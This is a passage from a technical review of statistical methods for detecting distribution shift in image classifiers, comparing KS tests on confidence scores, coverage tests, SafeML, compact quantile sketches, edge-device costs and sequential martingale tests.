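Rabanser and colleagues found that testing softmax outputs works better than testing pixels or using autoencoders. They did not run a KS test on the confidence score alone, so their results don't show whether testing ten outputs works better than testing one.

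Features from inside the network can detect changes better than its outputs can. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) takes the signals that pass along the connections of one layer and measures how far they are from the average pattern for each class in the training images. This gives K distances per image, and the paper applies the same K tests to them with the same correction. Averaged over all the paper's datasets and changes, the distances detected 41% of changes with 100 images, compared with 25% for the softmax outputs. With 1,000 images, the figures were 80% and 59%. When half of the MNIST images were strongly blurred, the distances detected the change 92% of the time with 100 images, compared with 5% for the softmax outputs.

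The method needs the network's weights, so it can't be used on a black-box network, and it brought no improvement under label shift. Testing the distances and the softmax outputs together gave unimpressive results, more likely because the outputs added little to what the distances already showed than because of the Bonferroni correction, which Arnal and colleagues blame. Going from 10 tests to 20 at α = 5% raises the threshold by less than 6%.

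### Ten cut-offs with guaranteed coverage

The entropy-based detector of Bar-Shalom and colleagues goes back to a single score per image, 1 − H, where

H = −(Y[1] ln Y[1] + … + Y[K] ln Y[K])

is the entropy of the softmax vector. H is 0 if one label gets everything and reaches its maximum, ln K, if all labels get the same share. The score therefore uses the whole vector, but it needs no correction for a thousand tests.

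The *coverage* of a cut-off is the share of images that score at or above it. The term comes from selective prediction, where a network answers only when its confidence is high enough. During calibration, the method takes ten target coverages, spread evenly from 10% to just below 100%, and searches the sorted reference scores for a cut-off to match each one. The number of reference images that pass a cut-off follows a binomial distribution, which gives a lower bound on the true within-specs coverage. The search for each target tries about 16 cut-offs. To keep the probability that any of their bounds fails to at most 1%, the method allows each a sixteenth of that 1%, as in a Bonferroni correction.

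In use, the method needs only the ten cut-offs and their bounds b₁, …, b₁₀. It computes the share ĉ_j of the batch that passes each cut-off and averages the shortfalls:

V = (1/10) · Σ_j max(0, b_j − ĉ_j).

A t-test then decides whether V is large enough for an alarm.

The guarantee covers the within-specs distribution as a whole, so a batch of 50 within-specs images will fall slightly short of a given bound nearly half the time by chance alone. The t-test, as described, underestimates this chance variation because it treats the ten results for each image as independent, although an image that passes a strict cut-off also passes every looser one. With ten evenly spaced cut-offs, the true standard error of V is about 2.3 times what the t-test assumes, which raises a nominal false positive rate of 1% to roughly 15% for small batches. An operator could avoid the problem by simulating within-specs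 batches to set the threshold, as in the mean test.

The published comparison avoids the problem too, because it uses the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used 49,000 ImageNet validation images as the reference set and drew the batches from the remaining 1,000, altered or replaced by foreign images. These are the average AUCs over all changes:

| Network | Test | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
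|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Coverage | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50 | KS per class | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MobileNetV3-S | Coverage | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| MobileNetV3-S | KS per class | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| ViT-T | Coverage | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ViT-T | KS per class | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The coverage test has a clear advantage with small batches, but this advantage disappears by 1,000 images. The per-class test does worse here because it takes the largest of a thousand gaps, which is often large by chance even in a within-specs batch. This affects AUC even though AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. On ResNet50, MMD on internal features matched the per-class test with 50 images, at an AUC of 0.87, but reached only 0.83 with 1,000. Bar-Shalom and colleagues had to limit MMD's reference set to 1,000 images because of the computation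 it requires, and this limit may have lowered its performance.

The coverage test was not always better. When ResNet50's images were zoomed out slightly, the per-class test did better with 200 images (0.91 against 0.76) and with 500 (1.00 against 0.94).

KS(conf) is also missing from this comparison. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that their detector did only slightly worse with plain confidence instead of entropy, but considerably worse with one cut-off instead of ten. KS(conf) uses plain confidence and checks every cut-off, so it would probably do about as well as their detector on these changes.

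### Where the 95 seconds went

Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that their detector is also five orders of magnitude faster than the per-class KS test. For a batch of 10 images and a simulated reference set of a million, their detector took 0.47 milliseconds and the KS test took 95.3 seconds.

Nearly all of the 95.3 seconds is avoidable. According to the paper's analysis of its running time, the slow test sorts every output's reference values again for each batch. Divided among a thousand outputs, 95.3 seconds is about 95 milliseconds per sort, which is normal for a million numbers. The reference values do not change between batches, so sorting them once during calibration is enough.

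KS(conf) works this way. Locating a new score among a million sorted ones takes about 20 comparisons, or 200 for the whole batch. KS(conf) is therefore an exception to Bar-Shalom and colleagues' claim that earlier methods need time at least proportional to the size of the reference set for each decision. The measured speed-up is not evidence against KS(conf).

The per-class test can use the same trick. With sorted reference values, a batch of 10 images and 1,000 outputs takes about 200,000 comparisons, which a modern processor completes in milliseconds. Memory then becomes the obstacle, since a billion 32-bit reference values occupy 4 gigabytes. Keeping only 1,000 evenly spaced quantiles per output would reduce this to 4 megabytes and shift each cumulative curve by at most about 0.001.

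### When confidence rises

V counts only shortfalls, so it is zero if the network is more confident on a batch than on ordinary images at every cut-off. The detector then raises no alarm, however large the batch. It would therefore probably miss the bobcats, as the mean test did.

It would also miss some frozen cameras. All copies of a picture have the same score, so they either all pass a cut-off or all fail it. If the picture is among the most confident 10% of within-specs images, its copies pass even the strictest cut-off, and the detector raises no alarm however many arrive. Any less confident picture produces a shortfall of at least 0.1 at the strictest cut-off, which is enough to raise an alarm once 10 copies have arrived. The detector therefore catches about nine in ten freezes, while KS(conf) catches all of them.

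NASNetAlarge gave the black-and-white noise high confidence scores that were bunched together, which makes it a borderline case. The detector flags the noise if the bunch lies just below the strictest cut-off, because too few images pass, but misses it if the bunch lies above.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not test frozen images or objects chosen because they raise confidence, so their averages do not reflect this weakness. Adding upper bounds on the ten coverages would remedy it, but the test would then have to divide the permitted false alarms between the upper and lower bounds.

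### SafeML and other distances between curves

The KS statistic is only one way to measure the distance between two cumulative curves F and G. SafeML, a family of monitors that Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, offers several:

- the KS statistic itself;
- the Wasserstein distance, the area between the curves;
- the Cramér–von Mises distance, based on the average squared gap;
- the Anderson–Darling distance, which is similar but gives more weight to the two ends.

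If every score is 0.9 and a fault lowers a tenth of them to 0.8, the KS statistic is 0.1 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. If the fault lowers them to 0.1 instead, the KS statistic is still 0.1, but the Wasserstein distance rises to 0.08. The Wasserstein distance reflects how far the scores have moved, so it may better indicate how serious the fault is. But it depends on the scale of the scores, so it has no universal thresholds, and SafeML estimates its significance by resampling the data.

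SafeML can compare any features, including pixels and internal activations, separately for each predicted class. If the distance is small, the system may rely on the classifier. If it is moderate, the system should collect more data, and if it is large, the system should hand over to a human or a fallback.

The original method did not specify how many images to collect or how large a distance is too large. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, try to answer both questions. They choose the batch size by power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. In a driving simulator, with classifiers that distinguish safe, moderate and dangerous driving, the largest number needed was 91. They added a 30% margin to get about 120 samples, or four seconds at 30 frames per second.

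This number does not apply generally. The calculation uses Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so it does not account for changes that leave the average the same. With 120 independent samples and error rates of 1%, a KS test is guaranteed to be adequate only if the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is about 0.3 or more, and successive video frames are not independent.

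Farhad and colleagues start with a threshold equal to the distance between misclassified test samples and the training data, then raise it in small steps until the false alarm rate is acceptable. For one classifier, the average KS distance was 0.083 for misclassified samples and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. This approach bases the alarm on errors rather than on any detectable change, which would help with very large batches, where KS(conf) flags trivial differences. But it needs labelled data, and the operator can't choose a false positive rate in advance.

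It also rests on an easier task than real monitoring. Farhad and colleagues compared batches the classifier got entirely wrong with batches it got 80% right. Even so, they found no suitable threshold for the KS distance with moderate driving, and all the distances did much worse with dangerous driving. On German traffic signs, right and wrong classifications separated completely, but most of the wrong ones came from a class the researchers had left out of training. In operation, a batch mixes right and wrong classifications, which makes the gap smaller.

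More recent work uses SafeML as part of a larger system. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, simulate a platoon of vehicles that read speed limits from traffic signs. They measure the Wasserstein distance between each input and the training data separately for red, green and blue, and flag the input if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or lower. Without a Bonferroni correction, the false positive rate can be as high as 3%. A Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors. If the Bayesian network indicates that the sign reading is unreliable, the vehicle switches to a more cautious form of cruise control.

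Others have applied SafeML to intrusion detection and to drone inspection of wind turbine blades. DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites it. *Q-SafeML* (2025) extends it to machine learning on quantum computers and still lists threshold tuning as a challenge.

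## What the check costs in computation, memory and waiting time

A batch test requires computation for each decision, memory on the device, and time to fill a batch. KS(conf) uses very little computation and memory, so whether it is useful usually depends on the waiting time.

### Arithmetic beside the network's own running time

Calibration runs the network on n reference images and sorts their scores. Sorting takes time proportional to n log n. Sun and Lampert use 50,000 reference images, so sorting takes roughly 780,000 comparisons, which is a trivial amount of computation.

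Running the network takes much longer. Sun and Lampert timed their networks on a Raspberry Pi Zero, a weak single-board computer, where MobileNet25 took 682 milliseconds per image and SqueezeNet took 2,288. The other three networks did not fit in its memory. MobileNet25 would take about nine and a half hours to classify the reference images on the Pi, compared with 17 seconds on a server GPU in batches of 100.

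Calibrating on the server and copying the result to the device works only if both run the same software. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) advises developers to version a model together with its preprocessing constants and quantization settings, because small changes in preprocessing can alter the model's behaviour in the field. Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. If the device runs an 8-bit version and the reference scores come from a 32-bit one, KS(conf) may raise alarms even though the images have not changed. The server should therefore run the 8-bit version too.

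In use, the test looks up each new score among the sorted reference scores, which takes about 16 comparisons. Sorting a batch of 1,000 adds about ten comparisons per score, and the KS formula adds two subtractions. That makes about 28 steps per image, or 28,000 per batch. For a batch of m scores and a reference set of n, Sun and Lampert give the total as O(m log n), which holds if the batch is no larger than the reference set.

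Even at a microsecond per step, which is slow, the batch test takes 28 milliseconds for a thousand images. MobileNet25 takes more than 11 minutes to classify the same images on the Pi, about 24,000 times as long.

### Shrinking the reference table

The test stores the n reference scores, so its memory use is O(n). At four bytes each, 50,000 scores occupy 200 kilobytes, and a batch of 1,000 adds 4 kilobytes. MobileNet25's half a million parameters take about 1.9 megabytes, so the reference scores add about a tenth to that. The extra memory is not a problem on a Raspberry Pi, but it may be a problem on a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of working memory.

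Sun and Lampert suggest a *t-digest*, a compact summary of a distribution. *Computing Extremely Accurate Quantiles Using t-Digests* (Dunning and Ertl, 2019) describes the method. It groups neighbouring scores into clusters and keeps only the mean and count of each. New scores collect in a small buffer. When the buffer is full, the algorithm sorts these scores together with the existing clusters and merges neighbours wherever the merged cluster stays below a size limit. To find the share of scores below some value, it adds up the counts of the clusters below that value and interpolates between the two nearest means.

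Memory use depends on a compression parameter δ, not on n. The arrays have a fixed size, which suits small devices. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* recommends bounded buffers and static memory allocation for such devices.

The usual size limit is not very well suited to a KS test because it keeps clusters small at both ends of the distribution, which helps in estimating extremes such as the slowest 0.1% of response times, but allows larger clusters in the middle. With δ = 100, a middle cluster can hold about 3% of all scores. If those scores are unevenly spread, the curve could be off by one or two percentage points, while the alarm threshold for 1,000 images is only 5.1 points. *Theory meets Practice at the Median* (2021) considers δ = 100 highly accurate, but it assumes that values are spread uniformly over their range, whereas confidence scores cluster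 near 1.

The KS statistic depends on the largest error anywhere on the curve, so clusters of equal size are the better choice. Dunning and Ertl offer a linear size limit for this, which caps each cluster at 2/δ of the scores. With δ = 1,000, the cap is 0.2%, and the digest has at most about 1,000 clusters, or 8 kilobytes.

Sun and Lampert say that such structures approximate the curve to arbitrary precision. But Dunning and Ertl note that clusters built up from a stream can overlap slightly, which makes rigorous error bounds difficult, although they say the estimates are accurate in practice. A developer can check the accuracy for a particular network by comparing the digest with the fully sorted scores once, on a larger computer.

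A t-digest is necessary only if the device has to calibrate itself without storing all the scores at once. If a laptop can sort the scores, it is simpler to copy 1,000 evenly spaced quantiles to the device, as with the per-class test. For KS(conf), these quantiles take only 4 kilobytes.

Counting the batch's scores instead of storing and sorting them saves still more. Suppose the device stores 200 cut-offs that divide the reference scores into equal shares, with a counter for each share. Each new image raises one counter. At the end of the batch, the device computes running totals of the counters and compares them with the expected totals. Because the largest gap may fall between two cut-offs, this method can understate the KS statistic by up to 1/200, or 0.005, but it never overstates it and so adds no false alarms. The cut-offs and counters together take 1.2 kilobytes, however large n and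 m are.

The counters also take little bandwidth to send elsewhere. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* recommends logging aggregate confidence in the field, since this can reveal a change without storing personal data. An average would miss changes such as the bobcats, which raised the networks' confidence. The 200 counters fit into 400 bytes and are all a server needs to run the whole test.

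### Testing again after every image

With separate batches, the operator gets a result only when a batch is full. A sliding window drops the oldest score and adds the newest, so it gives a result after every image. Repeating the whole test each time would waste computation, and *Fast Unsupervised Online Drift Detection Using Incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (dos Reis, Flach and colleagues, 2016) shows how to avoid this.

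The incremental KS test keeps all N scores from both samples in one sorted tree. Beside each score, it stores the difference between the number of reference scores and the suitably weighted number of window scores up to that point. The KS statistic is the largest absolute difference divided by the size of the reference set. A new score changes the differences for all higher scores by the same amount, and the tree can record that change for a whole branch at once. Adding or removing a score therefore takes O(log N) steps, and reading the statistic takes constant time. The result is the same as that of the ordinary two-sample test. The ratio of the two sample sizes must stay constant, as it does with a fixed reference set and a window of fixed length. Frouros' *IncrementalKSTest* is an open-source implementation.

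Sun and Lampert mention the incremental test as an option for even more restricted settings, but it saves time by using more memory. Each entry in the tree needs about eight numbers, including the score, the difference and the links. With 50,000 reference scores and a window of 1,000, the tree takes about 1.6 megabytes, eight times as much as the plain table.

KS(conf) can also work without the tree because its reference curve never changes. It only needs to keep the 1,000 current values in order, insert each new one, and redo the 2,000 subtractions. This takes a few thousand steps per image, or a few milliseconds at a microsecond per step, compared with 682 milliseconds for MobileNet25. The tree becomes worthwhile with much longer windows or much faster streams. With or without it, testing after every image creates many more chances of a false alarm.

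### How long a batch takes to fill

Collecting 1,000 images takes 33 seconds at 30 images a second and 16 hours and 40 minutes at one image a minute. The network's speed can also be the limit, as on the Raspberry Pi Zero, where MobileNet25 needs 11 minutes to process 1,000 images even if the camera delivers them faster.

Detecting a larger change requires fewer images. The table uses the batch sizes derived earlier, which guarantee error rates of at most 1% when the largest gap between the score curves has the given size.

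| Gap | Images | At 30 a second | At one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67 | 2.2 seconds | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| 0.2 | 265 | 8.8 seconds | 4 hours 25 minutes |
| 0.1 | 1,060 | 35 seconds | 17 hours 40 minutes |
| 0.05 | 4,239 | 2 minutes 21 seconds | 2 days 23 hours |

The times for 30 images a second are optimistic for video, since successive frames are not independent.

A change usually starts partway through a batch. If it starts near the end, that batch may contain too few affected images to trigger the alarm, and the test needs another full batch. With batches of about 1,000 images and a gap of 0.1, the delay can approach 2,000 images, which takes 67 seconds at 30 images per second or 33 hours at one image per minute. With a gap of 0.4, a quarter of a batch is enough to trigger the alarm, so the delay is at most about 1,250 images.

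Before the test raises an alarm, the classifier may label a thousand or more images under the new conditions. The test can therefore protect decisions that someone can still correct, such as a stock count or the labels in a photo archive, and decisions that the operator holds back until the batch has passed. An archive is the easiest case because all the images are available from the start.

A landing aircraft has little time to collect a batch of images. The runway network described earlier works at distances from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles, which an aircraft flying at 140 knots covers in 75 seconds. At 30 images a second, filling one batch of 1,000 would take nearly half of that time. A batch of 67 would take only about two seconds, but the test would then be guaranteed to detect only large changes.

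If the test runs once an hour, a camera that takes one picture a minute supplies only 60 images per test, enough to guarantee detection of a gap of about 0.42.

Pooling images from several cameras fills batches faster but can hide a fault in one of them. Suppose 100 shops each send one image a minute, and one camera develops a fault that produces a gap of 0.4. A separate test for that camera needs 67 images, which take 67 minutes to arrive. In the pooled images the gap shrinks to 0.004, so the test needs about 670,000 images, or more than four and a half days of data. Pooling makes sense for changes that affect all the cameras, such as a new product.

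### Aerial photographs and three open-source libraries

Almansour and Tonguz also timed their batch tests on aerial photographs, described earlier, and compared them with single-image tests. They intended the tests for drones, where computing power and time are limited. They trained their three networks on the RESISC45 collection and applied them to two others, AID and UCMerced. Accuracy fell by at least 4.6 points in every case, so an alarm would always have been justified.

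For single images they used six detectors from the library PyTorch-OOD. These are the results for ResNet18 on UCMerced:

| Detector | What it uses | AUC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | Largest raw score | 0.73 | 0.15 ms |
| Plain confidence | Largest softmax output | 0.72 | 0.25 ms |
| NCI | Internal features | 0.73 | 0.67 ms |
| ReAct | Edited activations | 0.73 | 0.69 ms |
| ASH | Edited activations | 0.71 | 0.99 ms |
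| Mahalanobis | Distance from class averages | 0.77 | 3.7 ms |

All six detectors are fast, but none separates the two collections well. A threshold that classifies 95% of one collection correctly misclassifies 83% to 88% of the other. The Mahalanobis detector takes 15 times as long as plain confidence, and its AUC is only 0.05 higher.

The times also reflect software overhead more than arithmetic. MaxLogit finds the largest of at most 45 numbers, which takes well under a microsecond on a processor, so nearly all of its 0.15 milliseconds must be overhead from the library and the GPU. Developers should therefore measure running time on the device itself, as *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* also advises, with realistic clock, compiler and power settings.

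Almansour and Tonguz took the batch tests from two other libraries and ran them on 16, 32 or 64 images at a time. They used Alibi-Detect's KS, Cramér–von Mises, MMD and density-difference tests, and NannyML's KS test and Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances. Given enough images, these tests generally detected the shift better than the single-image detectors did. Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test did well even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance rarely detected anything in small batches.

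The main text gives no false alarm rate for unshifted RESISC45 batches, so it is unclear whether the Cramér–von Mises test is very sensitive or raises alarms on almost everything.

The tests also need access to the network's internals, because they use the features just before the last layer. ResNet18 has 512 of these, and testing each one separately makes it difficult to use small batches. With a Bonferroni correction and α = 5%, an alarm requires a gap of about 0.56 in at least one feature with 16 images, or 0.28 with 64.

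Almansour and Tonguz did not try KS(conf), but their AUC for plain confidence indicates how well it would work. The formula that limits a threshold's AUC also holds if the largest gap between the cumulative curves replaces the total variation distance. An AUC of 0.724 therefore requires a gap of at least 0.26, which about 160 images are enough to detect at error rates of 1%. At 30 images a second, KS(conf) should detect this shift within about five seconds if the images are independent, even though confidence scores barely work on single images.

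The published computation times leave out most of the delay, because they exclude running the network, extracting the features and filling the batch. At 30 images a second, a batch of 16 takes about half a second to fill and a batch of 64 takes 2.1 seconds. On a drone that takes a photograph every two seconds, the same batches take 32 seconds and just over two minutes.

Computation time depended heavily on the implementation. Alibi-Detect's KS test was faster than NannyML's, although both compute the same statistic. Alibi-Detect's MMD test was faster than its KS test because MMD ran on the GPU, which can compare many pairs of images at once. All the measurements come from a server with a Tesla T4 GPU and 62 gigabytes of memory, so they do not show how long the tests would take on a drone.

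### Single-image methods on small devices

Lee and colleagues calculated how much computation and stored data various detectors add to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The computation figures are relative to one forward pass, an ordinary run of the network.

| Method | Extra computation | Stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | Less than 0.0001% | None |
| DART | 0.02% | 0.04 MB |
| ViM | 0.06% | 8.6 MB |
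| OODD | 32% | 5.3 GB |
| KNN | 64% | 10.5 GB |
| MDS++ | 113% | 25 MB |
| ODIN | 300% | Two numbers |

ODIN's second forward pass and its backward pass together add as much computation as three ordinary runs. If the same ratio held for MobileNet25 on the Raspberry Pi Zero, each image would take 2.7 seconds instead of 0.7. KNN measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest training images, so it stores 2,048 numbers for each of 1.28 million training images, which is too much for any small device.

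DART takes little computation for how well it detects foreign images, but it needs a good supply of them. In a test with plant and animal photographs as the foreign images, its AUC was 0.96 when they made up half of each batch and 0.70 when they made up a tenth. Lee and colleagues raised the lower AUC to 0.96 by starting with five evenly mixed batches and updating the averages more slowly, but a real deployment can't count on starting with such batches.

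A separate model for unusual images usually takes far more computation than a test on existing outputs. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) timed models that look for defects in industrial products. On a Jetson, a small computer with a GPU, three of the faster models took between 35 and 92 milliseconds per image. On a Raspberry Pi, the fastest took 560 milliseconds and the slowest 3.7 seconds. Speed was often misleading. For example, the fastest model on the Pi detected defects hardly better than chance. These models do a harder job than KS(conf), which cannot find a scratch on a single part. An operator who only wants to know whether the camera still works does not need them.

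Dedicated hardware can make the decision using very little time, memory and power. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a monitor built on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. The monitor checks eight numbers for each image, including the brightness and contrast of the input, some internal activations, and the confidence and entropy of the output. It flags the image if any number is outside the normal range for the predicted class. The ranges and patterns take up 720 bytes, the circuit uses about 7% of the chip's logic, and the estimated power is 151 milliwatts. A decision takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds, not counting the time to compute the eight numbers, which the prototype does on an ordinary processor.

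Sateesan and Dushku tested it with a small network trained on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged only 13.6% of photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. It caught 76% of images with a severe contrast fault, because contrast is one of the eight numbers, but at most about 15% of images with any other kind of damage.

The monitor did much better at detecting errors in the network's stored weights. When random bit errors lowered the network's accuracy by about 50 points or more, the monitor flagged at least two-thirds of all images. When the errors didn't affect accuracy, it flagged about 1%, its usual rate. Such errors should also shift the confidence scores, so on a device with unreliable memory, a KS(conf) alarm may be caused by memory errors rather than by the images.

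For persistent faults, the monitor raises an alarm if it flags two of the last three images. This rule detects the harmful weight errors within about a dozen images, but at 30 images a second it would also produce a false alarm every few minutes.

Waiting for more images before raising an alarm would make even the weak result on house numbers useful. Suppose the alarm goes off when the monitor flags at least 5 of 100 images. If the images are independent, the alarm goes off for about 0.4% of ordinary batches and misses about 0.1% of house-number batches. The only extra computation is counting the flags, and the extra delay is 3.3 seconds at 30 images a second.

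The table below compares the main methods for a network with 1,000 labels and 50,000 reference images, except for TERMon, whose network has ten labels. The detection figures come from different networks and images, so they are only roughly comparable. "New animals" are the unfamiliar kinds in AwA2.

| Method | Access needed | Extra computation per image | Memory | Images per decision | Detection strength |
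|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | Confidence score | One comparison | One number | 1 | AUC 0.54 to 0.64 for new animals |
| ODIN | Weights | Three forward passes | Two numbers | 1 | AUC 0.54 to 0.71 for new animals |
| KNN | Internal features, training images | 0.64 forward passes | 10.5 GB | 1 | AUC 0.76 for foreign images |
| TERMon | Input, activations, softmax vector | Eight summary numbers, then two clock cycles | 720 bytes | 1 | 13.6% of house numbers at 1% false alarms |
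| DART | Internal features | 0.0002 forward passes | 0.04 MB | 200 | AUC 0.96 for foreign images, if they are half of the batch |
| KS(conf) | Confidence score | About 28 steps | 0.2 MB, or about 1 KB with counters | 50 to 1,000 | Every batch of a single new animal at 1% false alarms |
| Coverage test | Softmax vector | Entropy and ten comparisons | Ten cut-offs and bounds | 50 | Average AUC 0.95 on ResNet50 |
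| KS per output | Softmax vector | About 28,000 steps | 200 MB, or 4 MB with quantiles | 50 | Average AUC 0.87 on ResNet50 |

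## Running the test continuously on images that are not independent

An hourly test at α = 1% raises about 88 false alarms a year, with a 21% chance of at least one on the first day. Lowering α to 0.01% reduces this to about one a year per camera, but a company that tests 100 cameras separately would still get about 88 a year in total. According to *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), monitoring pipelines typically use default thresholds that suit a single experiment, without accounting for repeated testing.

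A stricter false-alarm target requires more images. In the formula θ ≈ √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), lowering α from 1% to 0.01% raises ln(2/α) from 5.3 to 9.9, so the batch must be about 1.9 times as large for the alarm to go off at the same gap. The 40% increase calculated earlier is enough to keep the miss rate for a given change at 1%, because a larger batch also varies less after the change. Even limiting the chance of any false alarm in a whole year to 1%, by dividing that 1% among 8,760 tests, requires batches only 1.75 times as large at the same miss rate.

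An operator could instead keep α = 1% and react only to two alarms in a row. That also gives a false alarm rate of 0.01% if the batches are independent, but the operator has to wait for two full batches. A poor reference curve affects both batches, so the second alarm is weaker evidence than it seems.

### When one scene fills many frames

The KS threshold is calculated from the number of images in the batch, on the assumption that they are independent. Suppose each scene stays in view for ten frames and the network gives all ten the same score. A batch of 1,000 frames then contains only 100 different scores and has the same cumulative curve as a batch of 100. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold would have to be 0.161, but the test uses 0.051, the threshold for 1,000 independent images.

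| Frames per scene | Independent scores in 1,000 frames | False alarm rate at a target of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 500 | 14% |
| 5 | 200 | 66% |
| 10 | 100 | 95% |

At 30 frames a second, ten frames last a third of a second, and most scenes stay in view much longer. In the extreme case of an empty car park at night, KS(conf) gives the same result as for a frozen camera. Comparing successive frames usually distinguishes the two, because a working sensor adds a little noise to every picture.

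Sun and Lampert left this problem open. They wrote that the distribution of the KS statistic is hard to determine for dependent images, and that a version of the test for video might need a more involved, more empirical calibration. They used video frames from DAVIS in their experiments, but only as out-of-specs data and in randomly composed batches, so the results don't show how often the test raises false alarms on ordinary video.

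### Thinning, block calibration and matching references

The simplest remedy is to test only widely spaced frames. If scenes change every ten seconds, the operator can keep one frame in 300. Collecting 1,000 images then takes 2 hours and 47 minutes instead of 33 seconds, but the discarded frames contained little new information. To choose the spacing, the operator can take a within-specs recording, compute the correlation between scores k frames apart, and increase k until the correlation is close to zero.

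*Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* (2023) presents a more general check, which tests whether similar data points are close together in the order they were collected. In simulations, it reliably distinguished ordered data from shuffled data, even when the points were dependent but their overall distribution stayed the same.

Thinning does not help with slow cycles. At 3 a.m. every frame shows an empty car park, however far apart the frames are.

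Block calibration keeps all the frames and measures how much ordinary batches vary. The operator records a long within-specs stream, cuts it into batches just as the test will, computes the KS statistic of each, and chooses a threshold that only a share α of them exceed. With hourly batches, an α of 1% needs well over 100 batches, or more than four days of recording, and an α of 0.01% needs more than a year. The threshold may also be so high that the test becomes useless. If one night batch in ten has a KS statistic above 0.5, the 1% threshold is also above 0.5, and the test will miss some frozen cameras.

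*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that detectors using delayed labels had false alarm rates of 68% to 99% on two data streams in their original order when their thresholds were set on shuffled data. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to detect an added corruption. A correction for dependence explained only part of the false alarms, because the streams were also drifting. Images from an outdoor camera may well behave the same way.

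The reference set should come from whole sequences, collected in the same way as the batches. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) shows the effect of a mismatch in a test on e-commerce tables. The reference was the first 10,000 rows of one table, and each batch was the first 20,000 rows of a time-ordered block. In identifier columns, this difference alone produced a KS gap of about 0.20, compared with only 0.06 from the drift added for the study. The KS test raised an alarm at every position. Every test in the study also reacted at one position where a block ran into daytime traffic.

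For a camera with a daily cycle, the operator could keep a separate reference curve for each hour, but each curve would be based on fewer scenes. A month of recording supplies thousands of frames for the 3 a.m. curve, but they come from only 30 nights. If the picture hardly changes within a night, those frames provide closer to 30 independent scores than to thousands.

### Betting that the scores have changed

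Dividing α by the number of tests would be far too strict a correction for the extra false alarms of a sliding window, because neighbouring windows share almost all their scores. Sequential tests don't need this correction because their guarantees already allow for a check after every image.

One kind, the *test martingale*, measures the evidence as the wealth of a gambler who bets that the scores have changed. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe a simple version for a known reference curve. The gambler starts with M₀ = 1, and each image multiplies the wealth:

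M_t = M_{t−1} · (1 + η_t (Z′_t − ½)).

Here Z′ is the score's place on the reference curve, as in KS(conf), and η_t is the stake, between −2 and 2, which the gambler must choose before the score arrives. A negative stake is a bet on low confidence. When the network is within specs, Z′ averages ½ whatever came before, so the factor averages 1 and no strategy makes a profit on average. It then follows from an inequality Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of the wealth *ever* reaching 1/α, the level at which the test raises an alarm, is at most α. Such wealth processes belong to a wider family that statisticians call *e-processes*.

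With α = 1%, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 100. If the stake is always −1 and Z′ alternates between 0.1 and 0.5 after a fault, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.4 at every other image and passes 100 at the 27th image.

The martingale's guarantee is stronger than that of an hourly KS test. If 100 shops run the martingale on within-specs images for as long as they like, on average at most one of them ever gets a false alarm. An hourly KS test at α = 0.01% has a 58% chance of a false alarm in the first year alone. The KS test can match this guarantee if the k-th batch uses a false-alarm target of α/(k(k+1)), since these targets add up to α. For batches of 1,000 and α = 1%, its threshold then rises from 0.055 for the first batch to 0.108 after a year of hourly tests.

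Martingales do not solve the problem of dependent frames, however. If a quiet scene keeps Z′ at 0.2, the same gambler's wealth grows by a factor of 1.3 at every frame and triggers a false alarm after 18 frames, or 0.6 seconds of video.

Some tests of this kind have worked on camera images. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) uses a model to bet on which of two samples is more recent. If nothing is changing, the model should do no better than chance. The test detected a changed camera angle in all 100 trials, after 21.8 steps on average, and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a change. It raised two false alarms in 300 further trials without a change, run in a flight simulator with a taxiing aircraft, which is consistent with the 1% limit it is meant to guarantee.

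### Blind spots and small reference sets

A bet on Z′ − ½ gains only if the average rank changes, so it can miss a change that moves scores from the middle towards both ends. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* adds a second bet, on |2Z′ − 1| − ½, which is positive for scores near the ends and negative for those in the middle. In simulations with symmetric changes and 1,000 reference scores, the first bet detected almost no changes within 1,000 observations, while the second detected nearly all of them. Splitting the starting wealth equally between the two bets keeps the guarantee. One half must then reach 200 on its own, which takes only a few more images. On a frozen picture, at least one of the two bets gains, because no value of Z′ makes both of them zero.

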